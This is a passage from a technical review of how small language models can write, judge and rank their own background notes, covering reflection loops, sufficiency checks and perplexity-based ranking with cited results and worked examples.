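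The gap between the model's own choice and the majority vote closed at 7B mainly because the model disagreed with the majority less often, not because its judgement became good. The 7B model disagreed on 8 GSM8K questions, compared with 30 for the 1.5B model. Mirzaei looked at the questions where the two differed and exactly one was right. On GSM8K, the model was right in 12.5% of these cases at 1.5B, 21.4% at 3B and 20.0% at 7B. On MATH-500, the figures were 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3%. The model would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat majority voting. The 7B percentages are rough because there were so few disagreements.

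The self-writing procedure shows the judge one draft at a time, which at least avoids a preference for whichever draft comes first. Mirzaei acknowledges that scoring candidates separately might work better than choosing among them. A script can also compare the token probabilities behind each verdict, which carry some information about whether the context is enough, even in untrained models.

### Why reflection seldom turns into progress

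Small models may not notice when they are unsure. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions on eight models that reason at length before answering. The models ranged from Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 14B and included three Gemma 4 models.

While reasoning, these models often write words such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" and go back over their work. The researchers took 13,400 of these moments, using only problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each moment, they had the model continue eight times from just after the word, and eight times from just before it with all such words banned. The difference in the share of correct answers between the two sets is the effect of stopping to reflect.

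Small models paused to reflect about as readily as large ones did, but the pauses helped them less. So they can express doubt, but they make little use of it.

Reflection helped mainly where at least one of eight continuations would have reached the right answer anyway, which Lee and colleagues call an execution bottleneck. It did little where none of the eight succeeded, which they call a knowledge bottleneck. The distinction is blurry, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each continuation will still fail all eight 43% of the time.

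They then interrupted failed attempts at different points and inserted one of three texts:

- a prompt to reflect, such as "Wait, let me double-check."
- a short piece of relevant information from a much stronger model, without the answer
- the same kind of information, but from an unrelated problem

At knowledge bottlenecks, unrelated information had almost no effect, the prompt to reflect helped a little, and relevant information helped much more. These bottlenecks were far more common in science than in mathematics. This counts against self-written notes, because people want background text mostly for factual questions, where prompting the same model to reflect helps less than giving it relevant information. Smaller models made less use of the relevant information than larger ones.

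Writing notes could still help with an execution bottleneck. If the model has learned that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains but didn't connect this to cooking time, a second pass may be enough to make the connection.

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B to ask a larger model for specific information when it got stuck. On 1,158 hard problems, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. A strictly local system can't ask a larger model for help, but the result suggests that a small model can learn to identify what it is missing.

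Reflection also seems to do the most harm when the first answer was already good. In tests with ChatGPT, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found it more often harmful on questions the model reliably answered correctly, and more useful on harder ones. Ideally, a script would trigger reflection only on hard questions, but it needs a way to recognise them. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li and colleagues asked models to rate their own understanding of a question and its context. The ratings didn't reliably separate questions a model had answered correctly ten times out of ten from those it had got wrong every time.

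### Loops that report gains

Some results are much more favourable. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several datasets and averaged the results over several models, most of them large. Self-Refine beat a plain prompt by 4.7 points on multi-step questions, 5.3 on GSM8K, 6.7 on competition mathematics and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The GPQA gain looks inflated, because the plain prompt scored 18.6%, which is below chance for the four options GPQA normally offers. Some of the improvement may have come from more cleanly formatted replies.

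The same study supports the view that Reflexion needs its environment. With outside tools, it gained 7.2 points on multi-step questions and 3.4 on GSM8K, but without them it lost 11.2 and 18.8 points, respectively. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck repeating wrong answers. The study didn't compare any method with voting with equal compute.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Entrospect*, agree that Self-Refine fails in small models but think the loop is repairable. Their diagnosis is that a small model's feedback mixes good suggestions with bad ones, and that Self-Refine applies them all. Entrospect changes two steps:

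- The model lists its suggestions separately, and the script keeps only the one that most reduces the model's uncertainty about the revised answer. For a question Q, a current answer A and a revised answer A′, it picks the suggestion s with the largest H(A′ | Q, A) − H(A′ | Q, A, s), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- The loop stops when two successive answers have nearly the same meaning, according to a separate language-encoding model. The script never asks for a verdict.

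The table gives accuracy on 600 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | One answer with step-by-step reasoning | Self-Refine | Entrospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 91.3 | 88.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 44.3 | 80.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.8 | 56.8 | 69.7 |

The stopping rule seems to matter. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with five fixed rounds, accuracy on these problems fell by 1.8 to 8.9 points, so the extra rounds were damaging answers that had already settled. A script for notes could easily use the same rule, although notes that have stopped changing may still repeat the same mistake.

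Entrospect gained 2.2 to 7.1 points over a single answer. The paper's headline gain of up to 36.2 points is over Self-Refine with Llama, which had fallen far below a single answer. Yan and colleagues didn't test voting, though Mirzaei's voting gained 6.3 points over a single answer for Qwen2.5 7B on similar problems. They also didn't compare their choice of suggestion with a random one, so the gain could come from applying one suggestion at a time. They acknowledge that the selection is unreliable when the model is confident and wrong.

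Another approach is to train the model to reflect. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from 17 datasets. Whenever an answer was wrong, the model wrote a reflection and tried again. The researchers trained the model on reflections that led to right answers, and in some versions also trained it to prefer these over reflections that failed. Only 13.9% of the original reflections had led to a right answer. After training, Llama 3 8B scored 71.2% on the second attempt at a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 51.0% before.

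The method uses known answers to select the training data and, in the main tests, to decide when the model retries. This second use makes the scores hard to interpret. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, Llama 3 got 30.2% right on the first attempt. Being told that an answer is wrong rules out one option, so guessing at random among the other three would raise the total to 53.5% on average. The best version trained on LogiQA reflections that the model had written itself reached 49.4%.

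Li, Dong and colleagues also let the untrained model decide when to retry. The best version then scored 50.2%, well above 30.2%, but ordinary training on questions and answers, without reflection, had reached 46.6%. Another version fell from 43.8% to 32.8%. Before training, reflecting was no better than just trying again. Llama 3 scored 36.2% on LogiQA with a reflection and 38.8% without one.

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model attempts a task, and an outside checker reports whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model writes a reflection and retries. If the retry succeeds, training rewards the tokens of the reflection but not those of the answer. One task was to choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. The other, Countdown, was to combine three or four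 given numbers into an equation with a given result.

| Task and model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, with retry | Trained, first try | Trained, with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Functions, Qwen2 7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

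Retries can't lower these scores because the model retries only after a failure. More surprisingly, training raised the first-try scores, although it never rewarded a first try. Rewarding useful reflections seems to have improved the models' reasoning in general. Untrained models tended to write long, confusing and repetitive reflections, while trained models wrote shorter, clearer ones. This gives some support to asking for concision, although these models learned it from training on what worked rather than from being asked. The researchers also tried models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, but their answers and reflections were barely good enough to learn from.

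This method is hard to apply to notes because it needs a checker, and a script that can test an equation can't test whether a paragraph about boiling eggs is true. Someone with a few thousand questions and known answers could instead train the model by rewarding notes that lead to the right answer, and wouldn't need a checker after training.

How often a retry helps also depends on the task. In *R3L* (2026), which trains models with rewards from an environment, 73.9% of Qwen2.5 7B's retries at household tasks were better than its first attempt, compared with only 36.5% at online shopping. Cho, Kang and colleagues report in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that small models also struggle to revise their own programs without special training.

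### When a "no" brings new evidence

*ReflectiveRAG* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a small model judging sufficiency. In this system, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reads the question and the retrieved passages, then outputs "Sufficient" or "Refine". If it outputs "Refine", it writes up to three new search queries, the system runs the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the check repeats. After the loop ends, a separate filter removes repetitive and off-topic passages, and GPT-4-turbo writes the answer.

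The researchers mixed the relevant passages in with 50 million others. They tested the system on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, switching off one part at a time.

| Version | Exact answers (%) | Time per question (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.1 | 838 |
| No sufficiency loop | 53.2 | 814 |
| Three rounds every time | 59.1 | 1,090 |
| No filter for repetition | 55.9 | 835 |

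Stopping on the small model's verdict was faster than always running three rounds and gave better results, as a useful stopping rule should. The judge was no bigger than the Qwen2.5 model that approved all 300 of its own answers. The filter's contribution also suggests that removing repetition from a context helps, at least when most of the material is noise.

The 9.9-point gain is a little hard to believe. The judge asked for a new search on fewer than 20% of questions, so the new searches would have had to correct the answers to about half of those questions or more. New evidence can have a large effect, but Verma and colleagues don't report how often the judge was right.

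The important difference from the self-writing procedure is that a rejection here brings in passages that no model in the system wrote. When self-written notes are rejected, the question goes back to the same model that wrote them.

### The procedure as a whole

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on a small model. ReflectiveRAG uses a small model as the judge, but that model judges retrieved passages, and a large model writes the answer. In Entrospect, one small model revises its own text and uses its own uncertainty to choose between suggestions, but the text is the answer rather than context for it, and the model does not judge whether it is enough.

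A fair test would need several comparisons that loop studies often omit. The same model should answer with no notes, with one unchecked draft, and with a draft picked at random from those the judge accepted. It should also answer from several unchecked drafts, with the final answer chosen by vote and the same total number of tokens used. The researchers would have to record how often the judge rejected a draft and how often a revision made a good draft bad.

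## Ranking candidate context by perplexity

After the loop, the script may hold several drafts that the model has approved, and it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. This step matters most when the model approves drafts too easily. If the model approves everything, only the ranking can keep the quick-boil draft out of the final prompt. The step takes little extra computation, because the script only needs the probabilities that the model computes whenever it processes a text.

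### Four quantities with one name

For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)).

The script computes perplexity by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each token, reversing the sign and applying the exponential function. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one in ten, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the same quantity as P(x) to the power of −1/N, where P(x) is the probability of the whole text and N is the number of tokens. This measures how improbable the text is, adjusted for its length.

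People use "perplexity" for at least four different measurements. In the table, Q is the question, C is the draft, A is the model's own answer and A* is the correct answer.

| Quantity | Text scored | What comes before it | Available without the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context alone | C | Nothing | Yes |
| Context given the question | C | Q | Yes |
| The model's own answer | A | Q and C | Yes, once the model has answered |
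| The correct answer | A* | Q and C | No |

The perplexity of the correct answer is the closest to what the procedure needs. If the answer is a single token, its perplexity equals one divided by the probability that the model gives that answer, so it measures model-relative sufficiency almost directly.

The procedure presumably ranks each context by its perplexity given the question. The script's author must still decide whether the instruction to write background text should also come before the context, and this choice can change the ranking.

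### The price of a rare fact

Suppose a small model has written three drafts for the earlier question about Sarah FitzGerald, where the correct answer is squash. The bland draft describes a champion who dominated her sport through hard work. The squash draft names the sport and some of her titles, and the rowing draft describes an invented career in rowing. The numbers below are hypothetical, and each answer is one token long.

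| Draft | Average log-probability | Context perplexity | Model's answer and its perplexity | Correct answer's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | −1.2 | 3.3 | Tennis, 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Squash | −2.3 | 10.0 | Squash, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rowing | −1.6 | 5.0 | Rowing, 1.1 | 50 |

The bland draft has the lowest context perplexity because stock phrases are easy to predict, but with it as context, the right answer has a probability of only 15%. The squash draft raises that probability to 83% but ranks last because names and dates are hard to predict.

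Ranking the drafts by the perplexity of the model's own answer would rule out the bland draft, which leaves the model uncertain, and pick the rowing draft, which makes it most certain. The squash draft ranks first only if the drafts are ranked by the perplexity of the correct answer.

Real drafts won't always follow this pattern. If a model's training data covered FitzGerald's career well, the squash draft might be easy for it to predict, so experiments are needed to show whether the ranking helps.

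### Predictable prompts and predictable passages

Some support for preferring low perplexity comes from research on how instructions are worded. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that a model does a task better when the prompt uses language the model has often seen. They wrote a few prompts for each task, then used GPT-3 and automatic translation to turn them into roughly 100 to 180 variants. They averaged each prompt's perplexity over 1,000 inputs and compared it with the model's performance.

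The wording of a prompt made a large difference to accuracy. When sorting news articles by topic, the 175-billion-parameter model OPT got 40.9% right with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more predictable prompts, which have lower perplexity, tended to produce more correct answers.

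The pattern was weaker for the only small model, OPT 1.3B. Across seven classification tasks, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was clearly negative on three and close to zero on three. On the seventh, film reviews, it was clearly positive, so less predictable prompts did better.

These prompts were all reasonable phrasings of the same instruction, and none contained a fact that could be wrong. Background drafts differ in content as well as wording, so favoring familiar wording can mean choosing a draft with worse content.

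*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested perplexity on actual context. Llama 3 8B answered 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, using two Wikipedia passages for each. Three search methods supplied the passages: BM25, which matches words; BM25 with a neural model that reorders its results; and E5, which compares meanings. BM25 led to the worst answers and E5 to the best.

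The researchers then tried to predict answer quality and usefulness for each question. Answer quality is the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Usefulness is answer quality with the passages minus answer quality without them. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. "Search signals" are measures such as the top passage's relevance score.

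| Predictors | Quality: BM25 | Reordered | E5 | Usefulness: BM25 | Reordered | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search signals | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.216 |
| Search signals and context perplexity | 0.282 | 0.304 | 0.309 | 0.237 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| The answer's own perplexity | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.287 | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

Context perplexity helped to predict answer quality, but the gain was statistically significant only with BM25. It helped to predict usefulness only with BM25, and that gain was not significant. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weak search method returns passages whose perplexity varies more between helpful and unhelpful cases.

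All of these correlations are low. With a rank correlation of 0.3, a signal orders two randomly chosen questions correctly only about 60% of the time. The answer's own perplexity predicted quality about as well as all the search signals together, but it was worse at predicting whether the passages had helped, since a model can be confident in an answer it would have given without them.

Tian and colleagues give an example of how perplexity could catch a bad passage. The question asks who won the most NBA MVP awards, and the passage describes a six-time winner without naming him. Llama answered correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it. They argue that the missing name makes the passage harder to predict from the question.

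The procedure has to choose between several drafts for the same question, and this study didn't measure whether perplexity helps with that. Each question had only one context per search method, so the correlations compare different questions. They may arise because easy questions have both predictable passages and correct answers, and a question's difficulty doesn't help to choose between drafts for that question.

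### True and false statements in matching words

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on choosing between texts for the same question. They took 88,910 multiple-choice questions and had a language model turn every option into a statement. For a question about clouds, each statement began "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" and ended with one of the options. They then used 95 models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, to measure the perplexity of each statement by itself, and counted how often the true one had the lowest value.

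Many small models chose the right statement by perplexity more often than they gave the right answer when prompted. On one set of science questions with four options, the lowest-perplexity statement was correct 65–85% of the time. Accuracy by perplexity rose only slowly with model size, while large models did much better when prompted. Small models may have struggled with prompts partly because of the format, which required them to reply with a letter or the text of an option.

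So a small model's probabilities contain some information about what is true, but the signal is weak. In most of the models, the lowest and second-lowest perplexities were nearly equal. The comparison works because the statements are almost identical except for the answer. A checking model found that the statements had the same structure in 95% of a sample of questions. Two free-form drafts differ in nearly every word, and those differences can easily affect perplexity more than truth does.

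*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes a way to check for this. The method takes a correct and an incorrect version of a text and marks the pivotal tokens, the ones that make a version right or wrong. It adds up the absolute differences in perplexity at those tokens and divides by the total difference. In the egg drafts, the pivotal words are the ones about whether the egg takes more or less time. If most of the difference comes from "90 °C at 3,000 metres" instead, the ranking has little to do with which draft is right.

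A script could also imitate the matched statements by putting each draft before "An egg takes longer to boil in the mountains than at the coast" and before the same sentence with "less time" instead of "longer", then comparing the perplexities of the two sentences. The comparison would show which answer a draft supports and how strongly, but not whether the draft is true.

### Drafts made of probable words

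Self-written drafts are harder to judge by perplexity than retrieved passages. High perplexity on a passage written by a person can reveal that it conflicts with the model's knowledge or doesn't fit the question. But scoring a model's own draft with the same prompt that produced it only averages the probabilities the model used to choose the words, so the score isn't an independent check on the draft.

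The drafts also resemble each other more than search results do, because they come from one model and one prompt. Much of the difference in their perplexity will therefore come from random token choices and phrasing. Tian and colleagues found a significant benefit only with the search method whose results seemed to vary most, so the benefit should be smaller for drafts.

Picking the most predictable of several random drafts is similar to writing one draft with less randomness. Having the model choose the most probable token at every step could give much the same result with one draft instead of five. The purpose of writing several drafts was to get some variety, but the ranking discards the unusual ones, including any that contain a rare but necessary fact.

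Ranking by perplexity also does little to catch shared errors. A model assigns low perplexity to text that contains its own misconceptions, and a judge that favours predictable text will already have accepted them.

However, there is a good argument that ranking by perplexity would remove some hallucinations. A model tends to concentrate its probability on the right word when it has learned a fact, but often spreads it over many candidates when it hasn't, so invented names and numbers should have higher perplexity than learned ones.

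Averaging over all the tokens dilutes this signal. Suppose the model gives "squash" a probability of 0.6 and "rowing" 0.05. The log-probabilities differ by about 2.5, but in a draft of 100 tokens this changes the perplexity by only 2.5%. One unusual adjective elsewhere could cancel that difference. And once the draft has mentioned rowing, further details about boats and crews become easy to predict, so perplexity penalizes the error mainly where it first appears. Scoring only the names, numbers and conclusion would probably work better than averaging over everything.

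*Fairness or Fluency?* points out that an answer from a dataset can have high perplexity because its style is foreign to the model, even if its content is fine. To correct for this, it has the model write an answer in its own style, then merges that with the dataset's answer before scoring. Self-written drafts have the advantage of already sharing a style, since a single model writes them, so the script can skip this step.

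This advantage shrinks after revision. The model writes a revised draft in response to an earlier draft and a rejection, but the script may score it after the question alone. A sentence that was a natural reply to "this never mentions cooking time" can look abrupt without that remark. Drafts that passed on the first try may therefore score better than revised ones for reasons unrelated to quality.

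### What averaging does to long drafts

Dividing by N makes texts of different lengths comparable, but it also means that padding can lower perplexity. Suppose a 20-token draft has an average log-probability of −2.0, which is a perplexity of 7.4. Adding 20 tokens of stock phrases with an average of −0.5 brings the overall average to −1.25 and the perplexity to 3.5. The padded draft ranks higher, although the padding adds no information. Repeating a sentence has the same effect, because a model can easily predict text it has just read.

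Ranking by total log-probability creates the opposite problem. The total is −40 for the short draft and −50 for the padded one, so the short draft ranks higher, but an empty draft would rank above both. The simplest solution is to compare only drafts of about the same length, for example by requesting exactly three sentences.

Averaging can also hide a mistake. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a simple task in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it. They assume the following:

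- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. Most current methods of encoding token positions qualify.
- The model always outputs the most probable symbol.
- For some infinite string, the model copies every opening section correctly and gives each correct symbol a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.
- Probabilities never get so close to zero that their logarithms become infinite.

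Then, by the theorem, for any ε > 0 and every large enough N, the model miscopies some string of length N even though the log-perplexity of the correct copy is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is completely certain on the infinite string, so that γ = 0, the log-perplexity of the correct copies approaches zero, the value for a perfect prediction, as these strings get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model can copy and flips one bit. In a model of this kind, changing one symbol of a long input hardly affects the output probabilities, so the model writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The model gives the correct bit a low probability, but the formula divides that bit's contribution by N. For instance, if the model gives the missed symbol a probability of 0.0001 and every other symbol 0.99, the perplexity is 2.5 for 10 symbols, 1.1 for 100 and 1.02 for 1,000.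 In an experiment, Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with a good deal of noise, when copying long runs of zeros that ended in a one.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It proves that some failures with low perplexity exist, but not that they are common. Veličković and colleagues studied choosing between models and didn't examine ranking several texts with one model. The proof doesn't imply that the false draft will usually rank above the true one. It does show that a low average can't guarantee that every token is right, and the quick-boil draft is wrong in only a few words.

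### The perplexity of a verdict

Choosing between answers by perplexity has had some success. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for very hard science questions that can search the web and run programs. It produces five candidate answers, then criticises and revises them, and the model picks one and explains its choice.

The script measures the perplexity of this explanation, not of the candidates. A high value triggers more rounds of selection, in which the model sees its earlier choices and their perplexities. The candidates change order between rounds so a preference for a certain position doesn't decide the result.

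Tang and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 500 questions with OpenPangu, a model with 72 billion parameters. At least one of the five candidates was right for 216 questions. Repeated selection without perplexity picked a right answer for 147 of them, and adding perplexity raised this to 150, a very small gain. Perplexity seemed to help more in the first extra round, which added seven right choices when the model was given the perplexities and caused a net loss when it wasn't. Right choices also tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones.

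Scoring the explanation of a choice could plausibly work better than scoring the drafts. The explanation is about which answer is right, so hesitation in it should reflect doubt about the answer, while many of the words in a background draft have nothing to do with any doubt. The procedure could do the same by having the model explain its verdict on each draft and scoring that explanation. However, a small model that is confidently wrong about the physics would still write a fluent explanation, and the tests used a much larger model with access to outside information.

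### When the correct answer is known

Researchers who have questions with known answers can use the correct answer's perplexity to train a system. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSet*, did this to teach Llama 3.1 8B which combinations of retrieved passages to select:

1. For each training question, the model selects several different sets of passages.
2. For each set, the script computes H, the logarithm of the correct answer's perplexity after the question and the passages.
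3. It computes the same value without any passages, H₀, and takes the difference ΔH = H − H₀.
4. Sets with a ΔH of zero or less count as good examples, and the others as bad ones.
5. Training then teaches the model to prefer the sets with the best scores.

Subtracting H₀ matters because a model that can already answer correctly without a draft will give the answer a high probability after any passage. Suppose the correct answer in the FitzGerald example has a perplexity of 5.0 without a draft. Then ΔH is about +0.29 for the bland draft and −1.43 for the squash draft. Because its ΔH is positive, the bland draft counts as harmful despite its low context perplexity.

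After training, the model selects passages without seeing the answer. Training raised the system's share of correct answers from 38.2% to 38.8% on HotpotQA and from 72.4% to 75.4% on trivia, but left it at 10.8% on MuSiQue. The gains are modest, but the method would transfer easily to self-written context. Someone with a few thousand questions could have a small model write several drafts for each, label the drafts by ΔH and train the model to prefer the good ones.

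The correct answer's perplexity has a weakness of its own, because it depends on the exact wording of the reference answer. If the reference is "Peter Bergmann" and the model would say "Bergmann", the perplexity can be high although the model is right. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, avoid this by working with meanings:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness.
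2. A second model, trained to detect whether one text implies another, groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The script adds up the probabilities of the answers that match the reference.
4. It repeats these steps with the retrieved passages in the prompt.

The usefulness of the passages D is the change they make to the probability of the correct answer a* to the question q: P(a* | q, D) − P(a* | q). This nearly matches the earlier definition of utility as a gain in accuracy. Dai and colleagues call their measure "semantic perplexity", but it is a probability, so higher values are better.

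The method needs the reference answer, so it can't rank drafts in normal use, but it would be a good way to test perplexity ranking. A researcher could have a small model write five drafts for each of a few hundred questions, measure how much each draft raises the probability of the correct answer, and check whether the draft with the lowest context perplexity raises it more than a randomly chosen one. This experiment would take little compute and provide better evidence than the studies of retrieved passages can.

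When averaging the correct answer's perplexity over many questions, it helps to check accuracy too. Veličković and colleagues show that confident mistakes weigh heavily in such averages. By their formula, a model that is right 70% of the time and always 95% confident has a perplexity of 2.5, while one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a better (lower) perplexity of 2.0. So a set of drafts that makes a small model both more accurate and more confident could still worsen its average perplexity.

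### A second model as scorer

If a model can't independently check its own text, another model might be able to. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question, then compute the answer's perplexity from a second model's probabilities. In their example, Llama 3 8B incorrectly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that year a low probability.

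The tested pairs were drawn from seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUROC averaged over the pairs. "Own uncertainty" is the entropy of the answering model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spread its probability at each token.

| Questions | Own perplexity | Own uncertainty | Second model's perplexity |
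|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.607 | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.533 | 0.584 | 0.623 |
| Trivia without passages | 0.687 | 0.779 | 0.750 |

The second model's perplexity did better than the first model's own perplexity on all three. On school mathematics, where the answers include several steps of working, the first model's perplexity was barely better than chance, so it may also work poorly for scoring longer self-written texts such as background notes. On trivia, the first model's own uncertainty did best.

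The second model doesn't have to be bigger than the first. When OLMo 7B answered the exam questions, Qwen 7B's perplexity on the answers gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for OLMo's own perplexity. Qwen got 72% of these questions right and OLMo got 56%, so some of the benefit comes from Qwen's knowledge. In every pair tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first.

The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. When Mistral 7B answered trivia questions that came with passages and Qwen 7B read the answers, the two models were almost equally accurate and the AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

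Perplexity under the second model worked much better than prompting that model to judge whether the answer was correct. On the exam questions, in pairs where the second model was clearly more accurate, the AUROC was 0.75 with perplexity and 0.52 with the prompted judgment. Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked as well as perplexity or better, with an AUROC of 0.76 on exam questions and 0.90 on school mathematics.

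These experiments scored answers, most of them short, so a wrong word made up a large part of the text. In a whole draft, a wrong word would affect perplexity much less, whichever model computed it. A second model's perplexity would also penalise the first model's style, which doesn't happen when a model scores its own drafts. If a laptop can hold two small models, it is therefore probably better to have each model answer from every draft and compare the answers.
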